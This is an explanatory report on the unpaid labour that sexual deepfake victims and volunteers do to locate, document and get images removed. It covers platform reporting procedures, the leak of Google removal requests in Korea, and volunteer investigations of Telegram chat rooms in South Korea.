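# Unpaid work by victims and volunteers to find and remove sexual deepfakes

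## Sexual deepfakes and the work of removing them

A sexual deepfake is an image or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) to show a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without that person's consent. It is a form of intimate image abuse, which is making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone, real or synthetic, without their consent. The person shown is called the victim, though many researchers and support groups prefer "survivor" or "victim-survivor".

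Removing a sexual deepfake from the internet takes far longer than deleting a single copy, because copies spread and each service that hosts one has its own removal procedure. A few charities and public agencies employ people to do this work. Much of the rest falls to victims, their friends, and volunteers, meaning people other than the victim who search, document or report without pay. The problem is best documented in South Korea. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how women there held mass protests against secretly filmed sexual images in 2018, then protested again six years later over a wave of deepfakes.

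### From one photo to many copies

A sexual deepfake starts with an ordinary picture of a clothed person, such as a school portrait or a profile photo. An image-generating model has learned from a very large number of pictures how faces, bodies and clothes tend to look, and from one photo it can produce a new picture that keeps the face and invents the rest. The body is not the victim's, but anyone who knows the victim will recognise the face. Shultz (2026) wrote in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study of members of parliament across the European Union, that a single official portrait is enough. The maker needs no skill, since a nudify app, a product whose main use is to turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude, does the whole job. Developers are the companies and individuals who train image-generating models or offer products built on them. Some developers publish open-weight models,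 whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control, so a sexual deepfake may come from a private computer with no company in a position to notice.

The copies end up on platforms, meaning any service where users post, share or find content, including social networks, messaging apps and search engines. Cha and colleagues describe chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram where people from the same community or institution pooled photos of women and girls they knew, with victims at more than 500 South Korean schools. Nobody outside a closed chat room can search it. Social networks are easier to search, but images spread through them quickly, and UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) warns that the danger grows when a network has its own image generator, because users can then make and post images in the same place.

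Dedicated sites collect the images and index them by name. Some of the pages Shultz found had no deepfake to remove. They showed a politician's biography and ordinary photos beside a link to a nudify app that a visitor could use to make one in a few clicks. More than a month after authorities seized one large site, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google.

### The eight tasks

Between the making of an image and its disappearance lie eight tasks, in roughly this order.

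| | Task | What it involves | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning that the image exists | Coming across it, or hearing of it from someone who has | Victim, friend, volunteer, police, platform |
| 2 | Searching for copies | Looking through search engines, social networks, dedicated sites and chat rooms | Victim, friend, volunteer, charity, state agency; a platform on its own service |
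| 3 | Saving evidence | Recording the image, its address, the account name and the date | Victim, friend, volunteer, charity, police; a platform from its own records |
| 4 | Identifying the maker | Linking an account or an image to a person | Police, platform, sometimes a volunteer or the victim; a developer that keeps records of use |
| 5 | Reporting to each service | Sending a removal request, a notice asking a platform to take down a particular image | Victim, or a friend, volunteer, charity or state agency on the victim's behalf |
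| 6 | Chasing replies | Following up requests that a platform has ignored or refused | Whoever sent the request |
| 7 | Watching for re-uploads | Repeating the search, or checking new posts against the old image | Anyone by hand; a platform automatically |
| 8 | Dealing with police | Filing a complaint, giving a statement, handing over evidence | Victim, with a friend, charity or lawyer in support |

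In South Korea, two public bodies do parts of this work. A state-funded national centre counsels victims of digital sex crimes and requests the deletion of material on their behalf. A standards commission (KCSC in older English sources) reviews illegal online content and requests its removal or blocking.

Many victims never begin the first task, finding the images. Nicola Henry, a professor at RMIT University in Melbourne who has led several surveys of the abuse, said in The QLDR's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) that some people may never know such images of them exist. Cha and colleagues see a long trend in South Korea, where victims have had less chance to notice the harm with each new technology. Someone who sent a partner a nude photo knows the photo exists, but the victim of a deepfake may have no reason to suspect anything.

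Searching for sexual deepfakes is slow without special tools. To check 5,872 parliamentarians against 160 sites, Shultz built eight custom search engines and ran the names through them over five days. When he tested the method on 100 invented names, seven matched real adult performers, which gives some idea of how many false leads a name search can produce. A name search also misses any copy posted without the person's name. Victims usually have only an ordinary search engine, and they have to look at the results.

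A victim who reports a deepfake quickly can lose evidence the police will later ask for, because when a platform deletes a post, the proof of who posted it may go too. When the victim is a child, a friend or volunteer who keeps a copy as proof may be breaking the law. UNICEF classes sexual deepfakes of children as child sexual abuse material and wants every government to outlaw possessing it.

The maker of a deepfake is harder to identify when the source photo was public. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that most victims of intimate image abuse knew the perpetrator, who in almost half of cases was a current or former partner. Those cases include real photos, which few people besides a partner may have, whereas anyone who has seen the victim's public profile could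 have made a deepfake.

*An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of reporting abuse. One found that the procedure differs from platform to platform. In the other, volunteers who tried to report simulated abuse ran into obstacles and froze in front of the blank box where they had to describe it, although nothing had happened to them. Among victims in the ten-country survey, 38.8% had reported to the police, an online safety agency, a website or a search engine, while 30.9% had told nobody. For every action on the survey's list, more of the people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful.

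Going to the police may be no easier for victims. On 7 October 2026 the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day filed a formal complaint about how forces in England and Wales investigate intimate image abuse. In #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* the three organisations use testimony from over 100 survivors and the forces' own data to argue that the police response is failing. Italy made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, but according to Shultz enforcement begins only when the victim complains.

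### What a hash is

Recognising copies is the one part of the work that computers already do at scale. They use hashes, which are short strings of digits that a program calculates from a file. CARE's *Children report record numbers of online sextortion attempts* (2026) compares a hash to a digital fingerprint. With the simplest kind, identical files always give identical hashes, but changing one pixel gives a completely different hash, so a cropped copy no longer matches. Image matching therefore relies on hashes that change little when the picture changes little. A basic version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. A resized copy gives almost the same 64 digits. The program counts the digits that differ and reports a match if the count is below a set threshold, so it sometimes misses an altered copy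 or flags an unrelated picture.

Hash matching finds copies of a known image by comparing these 64-digit strings. Nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash, so a victim can ask a platform to block an image by sending the hash instead of the image. Organisations can also share lists of hashes. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, keeps such a list. According to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the IWF adds AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs, because British law treats the two alike. But hash matching only finds copies of images that someone has already found. If the maker produces a second fake from the same photo, it has a new hash, and the victim has to start searching again.

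### Why the work counts as labour

Economists who study housework count an activity as unpaid work if a household could, in principle, pay someone else to do it, so cooking a meal counts but eating it doesn't. Most of the eight tasks meet this test, and in some places people are paid to do them. In the United Kingdom, the IWF and Childline, a helpline for children, run Report Remove for under-18s. According to the IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*, IWF staff hash the child's images and request removal of any that are online, while Childline's counsellors talk to the child. Victims without such a service do the analysts' work on pictures of themselves, without training or a counsellor's support.

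One objection is that burglary victims also spend hours with insurers and police, and nobody calls that a job. The comparison holds for some of the work, such as giving a statement. It fits reporting less well, because each report identifies a rule-breaking post that the platform would otherwise have to pay moderators to find. This does not settle who ought to do these tasks, but leaving them to victims is a way of allocating the burden.

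### How common the abuse is

The latest survey of adults in several countries, by Henry's team at RMIT, appeared in November 2026 and asked more than 7,200 people in Australia, Britain and the United States about AI-generated images. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7% had experienced at least one form of the abuse since turning 18. The survey counted people if someone had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them, shared an AI-generated image of them, or threatened to release one, even if no image ever surfaced. Google helped to fund the work.

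Results from other surveys differ considerably, largely because the questions differ. Umbach and colleagues surveyed people in ten countries, including South Korea, in mid-2023, and 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered their face or body to show them in a nude or sexual way. That figure includes ordinary photo editing. An earlier paper by Umbach's group reported a figure of 1.2% for deepfakes specifically. All of these figures are self-reported, a weakness that PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* also notes in a related paper by Umbach, Henry and others on the people who make and view such images.

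In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse. Shultz found the reverse. He identified 138 women and nine men in European parliaments whom the sites depicted or linked to sexual deepfakes, or one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Both results can be true, because the survey reached only people who knew what had happened to them and included threats and images that never left a private phone. Shultz counted what a stranger could find, and eight of his nine men appeared only in leftover search records. His count is probably the better guide to who needs removal work, although it covers only politicians and mixes actual images with those leftover records and with pages that merely link to a nudify app. Women in the RMIT survey also reported worse effects than men, including fear for their safety.

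UNICEF's estimate, the broadest for children, is that at least 1.2 million in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within one year. UNICEF modelled that total from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), a brief on ten countries in the same project, dates the end of the surveys to early 2025, so the estimate is already old.

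The British figures are much smaller because they include only children who asked for help. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports to Report Remove in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake. There were 397 such reports in all of 2025, 21% of that year's total. "Fake" here includes any manipulation, with or without AI. IWF analysts judged that 268 of the 420 met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material.

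Adelaide University ran a national survey of nearly 1,900 people aged 16 to 18 in Australia. According to ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026), AI featured in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse. SBS News' *AI fuelling online sexual harm for Australian teenagers, study finds* (2026) gives a figure of at least one young person affected in every final-year classroom, but this includes pupils who only know a victim.

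### Four views on who should do the work

Some people want a public agency to search for the images and get them deleted at public expense. Others want platforms to remove an image whenever the victim or a representative asks, with penalties for those that refuse or delay. Some go further and say platforms should search their own services without being asked, so that nobody has to find and report an image before it is removed. Still others want AI developers to bear the cost, arguing that the images exist because of their models and that developers are best placed to stop people from making more.

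## What victims have to do themselves

Each of the four proposals would take tasks away from victims, and the most detailed study of how much they do now is from the United States. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 adults there between April and August 2025. They recruited people whose intimate images someone had made or shared without consent, and who had at least begun to report it. Five of the 13 were under 18 when the abuse happened. The Zoom interviews averaged 106 minutes, and a consultant with crisis training joined each call in case the participant became distressed.

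A sample of thirteen people is too small to show how common an experience is, and this one is skewed. The researchers recruited partly through an advocacy organisation, which probably brought in some of the hardest cases, but they missed everyone who gave up before finding a form. Most of the cases also began with real photos rather than deepfakes. Deepfake victims use the same forms, so much of the evidence applies to them too, though a few differences tend to make things harder for them.

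### Finding the images and keeping proof

Victims often learn about the images from a friend. In the ZDNet Korea article *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* ("One day I became a deepfake victim"), 김 and 안 (2026) retell the case of a person they call A. A friend asked whether A was the person in a strange picture circulating on Telegram. Someone had made it from ordinary photos A had posted on social media. A contacted the national centre and gave its staff the address of a chat room, which they used to obtain the images.

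김 and 안 list what a victim who finds such an image should save: the post's address, a screenshot, and any related messages or chat logs. To get the centre's help, the victim then fills in application forms and submits them with the addresses. Victims can also report to the platform themselves or apply to the standards commission for a review. A criminal case needs a separate complaint to the police.

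Victims who search for their images have to look at them again. One participant in the American study, P8, lost nude photos in a Snapchat breach, and the stolen photos were posted alongside identifying details on sites that exist to host such material. P8 no longer had the photos, so could only report them by finding them on the site and taking screenshots. P8 deleted the screenshots afterwards, then had to repeat the process five more times because reports failed or the images came back. Other participants had to look through dozens of pages of other victims' pictures to find their own.

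Victims of deepfakes never had the image, which limits their use of StopNCII, a service run by a British charity. StopNCII turns an image into a hash on the victim's own device and sends the hash to participating platforms. As Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) point out in *Mapping the Burden*, it can only hash a file that the victim has. They also warn that repeated searching can do damage. Search engines and recommendation systems may treat the searches as a sign of interest and rank the images higher, and a violent partner who has put spyware on the victim's phone may see the searches. Harlan and colleagues did not measure either effect.

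Some of the things people do to protect themselves make abuse harder to report. After a man threatened to share nude photos of one participant, P4, she blocked and unblocked him several times on Reddit, and Reddit then would not let her report him. On Discord, she deleted messages she could not bear to see, then found she needed them for a report. Another participant, P10, was afraid of accidentally liking or forwarding the picture and alerting the man who had sent it.

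### The forms in 2021 and 2026

Five years ago, a victim could not count on finding a reporting form. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 services, from large social networks to pornography sites and forums. On each one, a specialist in cybercrime law tried to report a particular photo or video and to find a general page for reporting this kind of abuse. Only 24 of the 45 let a user report a particular item. Seven of those had an option that named the abuse, nine offered broad headings such as nudity or harassment, and eight gave the victim only a text box. Ten of the 45 services had a dedicated page for the abuse. Reporting an item took up to six steps. The review describes writing an account of the crime without support as daunting, and some volunteers later did freeze in front of such a text box.

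Harlan and colleagues worked through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. All seven had a way to report intimate images shared without consent, and each had at least one way to do so without an account. Reddit lists the abuse among its main headings. X has an option for reports under the Take It Down Act, the US law that has required platforms since May 2026 to remove such images within 48 hours of a request.

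This is real progress, but the comparison overstates it, because the 2026 review covers seven of the largest services and none of the small sites that De Angeli and colleagues included. Victims on the big platforms now have to choose between reporting routes with little guidance. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat each have several and don't indicate which gets a faster or more expert review, and Snapchat asks victims to use two of them. Facebook and Instagram put the abuse under bullying or adult content, and TikTok puts it under violence or sexual content. Snapchat's heading refers to leaked nudes, which is a poor fit for someone who never took one. Neither X's policy nor Google's expressly mentions AI-generated images.

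Someone stole erotic photos from P11, an interview participant, set up an Instagram account in P11's name and built a private website to solicit sex from P11's followers. This was impersonation, harassment and a sexual content violation at once, but Instagram's form allowed only one category. P11 searched online for the one most likely to get a response, and worried that picking different categories in different reports would count against them. Other participants encountered forms that allowed only two sentences or did not work on a phone. P5, whose pictures spread to many sites, would learn one site's procedure and then find the pictures on another.

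Victims can sometimes use copyright law instead of a platform's reporting menus. In the United States, someone who owns the copyright in a photo can demand its removal under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and Qiwei and colleagues say legal experts still mainly recommend this route. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites an earlier audit of X in which copyright reports led to prompt removal, while reports of non-consensual nudity led to none in three weeks. But the person who posted the image may learn who complained, and the victim of a deepfake may not own the copyright in the source photo, for example if it was a school portrait taken by a photographer.

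### Waiting, chasing and starting again

Interviewees complained most often that platforms didn't respond or responded too late. P5's photo had been on Tumblr for two weeks by the time the company acted, and other sites had copied it. She thought a platform should take an image down as soon as someone reports it and review it afterwards. Harlan and colleagues recommend the same, and found that TikTok and X instead hide a reported post only from the person who reported it. Immediate removal could let people take down lawful pictures with false reports, so Harlan and colleagues also recommend a proper appeals process, which the American law does not require.

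None of the seven platforms offered a clear timetable or a way to ask a follow-up question. Harlan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. In that study, more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse got no reply from the platform, and 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get one. It predates the current laws, so the figures may have improved since.

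People respond by reporting repeatedly. P11 asked everyone who had noticed the fake account to report it, recruited another 10 to 15 friends, and reported it every day. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days. Victims can rarely recruit this many people, because they would have to tell their friends what the pictures show. P11 could do it because the visible offence was impersonation.

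Reporting can also harm the victim. P4 reported a man on Discord who had offered to pay her for sexual images while she was a minor, and server moderators banned her for several days for endangering herself. When she later reported to Reddit, she left things out because she feared another ban.

Removed images can reappear. P8 would get a link removed from Google, and the hosting site would notice and upload the photos again, sometimes within a day. For a time, P8 filed reports every two or three days. Figures from South Korea's national centre suggest that long cases are normal. Of the 1,616 victims of synthetic or edited sexual images it helped in 2025, 871 had started receiving help before that year.

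The time this takes varies widely. Three of the 13 Americans could stop reporting within a day. Others needed between several months and two or three years, and two were still reporting when the researchers spoke to them. Images could remain online after participants stopped, since some deliberately avoided finding out about new copies.

No one has timed the work across a large group of victims, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of it. Suppose a victim finds 40 copies and spends 30 minutes locating, documenting and reporting each one. That takes 20 hours. If a quarter of the copies reappear each month, dealing with those ten takes another 5 hours a month. After a year the total is 20 + (12 × 5) = 80 hours, or two full-time working weeks, and three-quarters of that is repeat work. The example assumes that every report succeeds the first time, and it leaves out searches that find nothing,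 which a worried person may make every day.

### Looking for the person responsible

Removing images does not stop someone from posting more, so many victims also want to know who did it. Lee Eun-eui, a South Korean lawyer who has represented victims of sexual offences, told 김 and 안 that a suspicion is rarely enough to start an investigation right away. Victims have to do much of the work of collecting clues that could identify the offender and handing them over. Lee added that some hesitate to take legal action at all because they don't expect the punishment or compensation to match the harm and the effort, even if the police find the offender.

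Participant P3 had more resources than most. Someone had posted her intimate photos on several sites and used Instagram to send her personal details to people she knew. Her lawyer needed almost seven weeks, and lawsuits in more than one state, to find out from Instagram who was behind the messages. P3 blamed the company for hiding behind privacy, though she accepted that it should release user data with care. Some barrier is hard to avoid, because if Instagram named an account's owner to anyone who claimed to be a victim, stalkers would make the same claim. Someone with legal authority has to make the request, and for a victim without a lawyer that means the police.

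Qiwei and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 30% of adults who had gone to the police about intimate image abuse found it helpful. When P8 reported the stolen photos, the officer said he could not help and pointed out that P8 had taken the pictures and put them on Snapchat. That remark would not apply to a deepfake victim, who took no such picture.

### Institutional betrayal

Qiwei and colleagues explain what they heard as institutional betrayal, a concept from psychology. It happens when an institution that people depend on adds to a trauma by how it responds or by failing to respond. Psychologists developed the idea by studying schools, churches, workplaces and the armed forces, and they measure it with a questionnaire of 12 items, such as whether the institution made the experience hard to report or punished the person for reporting it. The researchers used these items to categorize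 what participants had said, without giving them the questionnaire, and found examples of nearly every item, especially difficult reporting and inadequate responses. Instagram decided that accounts using P3's nude photo as a profile picture broke no rules, which counts as denying the experience, and P4's ban counts as punishment.

The concept distinguishes the harm done by the person who posts the image from the harm done by the company's choices about menus, staffing and review, though victims tend to feel the two as one. The company could make those choices differently, and Qiwei and colleagues conclude that better design could prevent part of the psychological damage.

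The interviews support that conclusion but don't measure it. Nobody compared these 13 people with victims who had an easy time, and researchers who sort testimony under the headings of a betrayal questionnaire will tend to find betrayal. The theory also treats trust as a precondition, but P12 expected little, having already seen Facebook handle reports of scams badly. The researchers reply that even participants without trust were dependent, since only the platform could take the image down. The argument from dependence does seem stronger than the one from trust, and it also applies to people who have never used the platform.

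Earlier research that Qiwei and colleagues review links intimate image abuse to depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and suicidal thoughts, with effects comparable to or worse than those of physical sexual assault. Their own participants described losing online spaces they had valued. P2 used to post constantly and now hardly posts. P5 abandoned Facebook and Instagram accounts she had worked on for years. People who organise, sell art or find company online lose income or friends as well as a pastime when they withdraw.

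Participants mostly wanted someone else to do the work. "I am tired, and I need someone who's an expert in this," P3 said. They wanted people to help with decisions and distress, and software to take over the repetitive parts, such as finding each site's form. They also wanted platforms to reply, and P11 would rather have been told plainly that a platform would do nothing than wait without an answer.

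### What happened to requests sent to Google

P8 had worried about sending the screenshots to Google in case hackers got hold of them. In South Korea, removal requests that victims of digital sex crimes had sent to Google became public in 2026 without any hacking. On 25 August the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family learned that anyone could read them on an outside website. According to *언론사 문의 때까지 '구글 성범죄 피해정보 유출' 파악 못한 정부* (이, 2026), the government had not known until a news organisation asked about it.

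The documents reportedly contained names, workplaces, schools, phone numbers and detailed accounts of the harm (Park, 2026, *Korea's Gender Ministry mulls legal action against Google*). Some came from victims and some from organisations acting for them. A Chinese summary of Korean press reports adds that they included ages and pleas for help, and that requests from government agencies were also exposed (姜, 2026, *韩媒：涉嫌泄露"数字性犯罪"受害者个人信息，谷歌公开致歉*).

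The pages also included the web addresses of the images. 한국사이버성폭력대응센터, a Korean support group for victims of online sexual violence, made this its main complaint in a call to protest, *디지털성폭력 삭제요청 유출사태, 피해촬영물 유포와 다름없다* (2026), whose title equates the leak with distributing the images. The comparison is fair, because Google can't act on a removal request unless it includes the image's location, and anyone who reads a published request can learn where the image is and whom it shows.

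Officials did not name the website, citing privacy. Park describes it as a research database in the United States, and the support group describes it as the project site of a research institute that has an agreement with Google. Google had passed the requests on to this partner. Archives of removal requests legitimately help researchers see who is asking search engines to hide what, and catch companies or politicians trying to bury criticism, but they should not include readable requests from victims of sexual abuse.

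By 9 September the site had removed or blocked about 200 postings, 15 of which contained identifying information, according to Park. Two days later officials put the number of potentially identifying records at about 20, and said duplicate links meant this was not necessarily 20 people (Jung, 2026, *Korea demands years of Google records over sex-crime victim data exposure*). The site had blocked every request from Korean individuals and support organisations from about 1 a.m. on 7 September. A government ministry in direct contact with Google's executives waited nearly two weeks to get victims' details off the site.

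Google apologised on 9 September in a statement under the name of Amanda Storey, a vice president whose responsibilities include trust and safety. 姜 reports that Google called the disclosure unintended and said the notices confirmed to contain exposed information had been permanently deleted from the site's servers. Google also promised the ministry in writing that it would not share material from future Korean removal requests with outsiders. The minister, Won Min-kyung, said nobody should dismiss the matter as a system error.

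The ministry and the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the broadcasting and internet regulator, then began examining whether Google had broken laws on sexual crimes, telecommunications and information networks, and asked whether there had been similar cases since 2018. The ministry was also considering a criminal complaint. Separately, the Personal Information Protection Commission had demanded records from Google on 7 September. According to NewsTomato's *개보위, 구글 '디지털성범죄 피해정보 유출' 조사 착수* (2026), the commission wanted to know how much Google had handed over, for how long, and whether this was a standing practice or a human or technical error. 김 (2026), in *구글 '디지털 성범죄 피해 정보 유출' 사건에 정부 한목소리*, reports that the regulators were looking at other platforms too. In mid-September officials were still establishing the facts.

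The answer to the privacy commission's question matters beyond Google. Platforms ask victims to prove who they are and that the image is abusive, so victims give their names and describe what happened. Relying on removal requests therefore leaves files on victims at every company they write to. If passing the files on was an error, it can be corrected, but if it was routine, every victim who reported in good faith was taking a risk that nobody had explained.

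### Paying someone else to do it

Some victims pay someone else to do this work, but most cannot afford to. Only a few of the 13 Americans had a lawyer. Those who did found platforms much more responsive, though still not reliably so, and said they were relieved to stop doing the reporting and following up themselves. Plans to sue a platform can also come to nothing. P5 spent years trying to get her photos off Tumblr and was preparing to sue when Tumblr banned all nudity in response to new American laws on sex trafficking. The ban removed her photos but made the case too much work to pursue.

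South Korea had an early commercial market for image removal. Firms known as digital undertakers charged victims to get images deleted, often from file-sharing services called webhards, where uploaders earned money from them. Cha and colleagues report that a police investigation found in 2018 that many of the undertakers had hidden links to the webhards. Often the same people owned or ran both, along with the companies that supplied software to filter out illegal files. These people made money when users shared an image and again when the victim paid to have it deleted.

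Honest firms have a milder form of the same problem, because a firm that charges for each removal earns more when images return. Customers are frightened and in a hurry, and they can't easily check the work, since the only way to confirm that a copy is gone is to look for it themselves, which they were paying to avoid.

In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued a firm that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish intimate images unless the victim pays or does as they say. The case was not about removing deepfakes, but a blackmailer can use a fake image as easily as a real one.

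Victims can get free help from the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's helpline in the United States and the Revenge Porn Helpline in Britain. But they have to know about these services, and the obvious place to learn about them is the page where they report the image. Harlan and colleagues found that only four of the seven platforms mentioned the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, and that X listed no support organisation.

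## Volunteer investigators in South Korea and elsewhere

Lawyers and helplines can take over the reporting, but they don't normally enter closed chat rooms to find out who is posting the images. Volunteers in South Korea have done this since before deepfake tools existed. Many are young women, some are victims themselves, and several began after the police told them nothing could be done.

### Soranet and the first campaigns

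Cha and colleagues divide the history of digital sexual violence in South Korea into four eras. The first, from the late 1990s, involved videotapes and early chat networks. Hidden cameras and file-sharing sites followed, then blackmail rings on Telegram, and finally deepfakes. Activists first took on a large role in the second era, when they opposed Soranet, a website where members posted and rated secretly filmed footage of women.

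The standards commission tried more than 200 times to block Soranet. Its servers were abroad, so the operators moved to a new web address and announced it on Twitter. Police often told women who came to them that such cases were too hard to trace. A small group of activists, Digital Sexual Crime Out (DSO), then began watching the site in real time. According to Truthdig's *Inside South Korea’s Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine*, they collected evidence and took it to the police, who worked with forces abroad to shut down the main servers. Soranet, which had more than a million users, closed in June 2016 after 17 years.

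Cha and colleagues describe how victims became less likely to notice the abuse from one era to the next. Because the police waited for complaints, this helps to explain why the work fell to activists. The commission could block an address without learning who ran the site or whom the footage showed, so someone had to go in and find out. The study relies on academic papers, news reports and legal texts and mentions activists only in passing, which makes it better evidence of the authorities' failures than of how the volunteers worked.

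### Team Flame and the Nth Room

In July 2019 two university students, Won Eun-ji and Park Ji-hyun, were investigating illegal filming when they found a network of Telegram chat rooms. The operators had blackmailed women and girls into filming themselves and sold access to the footage. The rooms had numbers, so the press called it the Nth Room case. The students worked under the name 추적단 불꽃, which English-language reports translate as Team Flame or Tracking Team Spark.

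Journalists had noticed the rooms before the students did. A newspaper described a secret Telegram room containing child abuse material in January 2019, and a magazine ran a similar story in April. The students stayed in the rooms undercover for months and documented what members posted, and by the end of the year the national press was covering the story. In March 2020 police arrested the operator of an offshoot called the Doctor's Room, and more than 2.5 million people signed a petition asking the authorities to reveal his identity. Investigators confirmed at least 103 victims, 26 of them minors. The courts sentenced the creator of the original rooms to 34 years in prison and the operator of the Doctor's Room to 40 years, later raised to 42.

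The police also set up a special headquarters for digital sex crimes. Lee reports in *Police Disband 'Digital Sex Crime Special Investigation Unit' After Arresting 3,500 Suspects* that the headquarters arrested 3,500 suspects in nine months and had 1,133 victims' videos deleted or blocked before it closed.

Some of the credit belongs to the police, who had arrested two of the network's operators in September 2019, before most of the public had heard of it. They later identified dozens of members by tracing cryptocurrency payments, which the two students of Team Flame had no power to do. The scale of the response is easier to attribute to the publicity. Yoon's *Something Even the FBI Couldn't Do, Done in Korea?* recounts that on 25 March 2020, the day police led the Doctor's Room operator past the cameras, the students said on the radio that other rooms of the same kind were still active.

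### Project ReSET

Project ReSET, a volunteer group that began tracking sexual exploitation on Telegram in 2019, has continued between scandals to document chat rooms, report them and lobby for changes in the law. In January 2020, 100,000 people backed a petition asking the National Assembly for international police cooperation, a dedicated investigation department and tougher sentencing. Two months later a committee declared the petition dealt with because parliament was already passing a bill against making and distributing deepfakes. South Korea therefore got an early deepfake law partly as a substitute for wider reform. ReSET objected that the bill left out most of what the petitioners had asked for.

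The group's monitoring has also filled a gap in the statistics. In October 2024 South Korea had no official records of how much deepfake pornography was online. ReSET said a random search of one chat room had found more than 4,000 sexually exploitative images, videos and other items, according to the Associated Press article *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict*. No better count was available, though this one was the group's own and a single room can't show the national total.

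Members sometimes find themselves in the material. Choi Seo-hee, who heads ReSET, told Truthdig that she had seen her old high school, her neighbourhood and the toilet of the subway station near her university on lists circulating online. She reckoned she could have been a victim three times.

### The Seoul National University case

The longest volunteer investigation of sexual deepfakes began with a former Seoul National University student known by the pseudonym Ruma. In the summer of 2021 a stranger on Telegram sent her sexual deepfakes of herself, with screenshots of a chat room where dozens of people had seen them. CNN (2025) reports that the police promised to ask Telegram for the user's details but warned her that the company rarely gave them out. Other students had received similar images. Asia Economy's *Seoul National University Version of 'N-bunbang' Exposed* reports that one of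 them was told only to write out a complaint, and that six months later the police suspended her case because they could not identify a suspect.

The victims then tried to work out who had made the deepfakes. The source photos had been their profile pictures on KakaoTalk, the messaging app most South Koreans use, and some were old pictures they had since deleted, so the person had probably known them all for years. When the victims compared their saved contacts, only one person appeared on every list.

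The police dismissed the victims' request to investigate him for lack of leads. The victims filed an objection with the district prosecutors and then an appeal with the high prosecutors' office, and lost both times. They then asked the Seoul High Court to order a trial, and it agreed. Courts grant about 1% of such requests.

If only one name appears in every victim's contact list, that is a good reason to investigate him, but it doesn't prove that he did it, since a mutual friend could have passed the pictures on. Five men were eventually detained over the case. Police caught the main offender by another route, and Asia Economy does not make clear whether he was the man the victims had named.

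The victims had asked for help from Won Eun-ji, by then an independent journalist, and most accounts say she spent about two years on the case. A report carried by NZCity describes how she did it. A male friend who had already infiltrated the group got her in, and she posed as a man whose wife worked at the university. The ringleader sent her images of victims and fantasised about rape. He wanted pictures of women in return, but Won offered photos of underwear. After more than a year of conversation, she asked whether he would like the underwear itself.

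Won and the police left underwear in a campus toilet, where security cameras filmed a man collecting it. To be certain, detectives asked her to arrange two more drops. At the third drop, on 3 April 2024, Won sent the suspect a Telegram message as officers confronted him, and his phone pinged.

Police identified at least 61 victims, 12 of them current or former students of the university. Cho reports in *SNU graduate sentenced to 10 years in prison over deepfakes* that the main offender had made about 2,000 items. A court sentenced him to ten years in October 2024. CNN later reported that his final term was nine years and an accomplice's was three and a half. Nearly three years passed between Ruma's first complaint and the arrest. The police provided the cameras, detectives and arrest powers that the case needed, but Won had to supply a suspect first. "For the police to investigate actively,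 victims need to provide more evidence," she said.

Other victims have investigated on a smaller scale. A South Korean high school teacher named Kim found sexual images of herself on Twitter in 2023. She feared that an official request for the user's details would take too long, so she and a colleague identified the student responsible themselves. A victim at Inha University entered a chat room of about 1,200 people and passed evidence to the police, according to Asia Economy's *Another Deepfake Sex Crime Emerges on Campus, AI Threats Accelerate*. In 2023, a victim at Soochow University in China infiltrated a chat room, then posted photos with different tags to different groups to narrow down who was leaking them.

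### The school map

In August 2024 the newspaper Hankyoreh reported on a Telegram channel with about 227,000 participants where anyone could upload a photo of a woman and get back a sexual deepfake. Social media users began compiling lists of schools with victims. Volunteers then launched Deepfakemap, a website that used media reports and anonymous tips to mark each affected school with a red dot. KrASIA's *My life is not your porn* describes South Korea's major cities as nearly covered in red.

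Within a week the lists named at least 500 schools and universities. In a two-day survey in late August, the Korean Teachers and Education Workers' Union counted 517 people as directly or indirectly affected. The Korea Times' *Korean women scurrying to take down selfies amid deepfake porn crimes* (2024) gives a much lower official figure of 196 reports to the education ministry from January to late August, ten of them involving teachers.

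These numbers measure different things. A school could appear on a list because somebody had seen its name on a chat room, whereas the ministry counted people who had come forward, which victims who had never seen the images could not do. The official total passed 900 students, teachers and staff by early November, which suggests that the ministry's first count was far too low but does not confirm the lists. The Associated Press noted in October that nobody had formally verified them, and the figure of more than 500 schools, which Cha and colleagues repeat, should be treated with the same caution.

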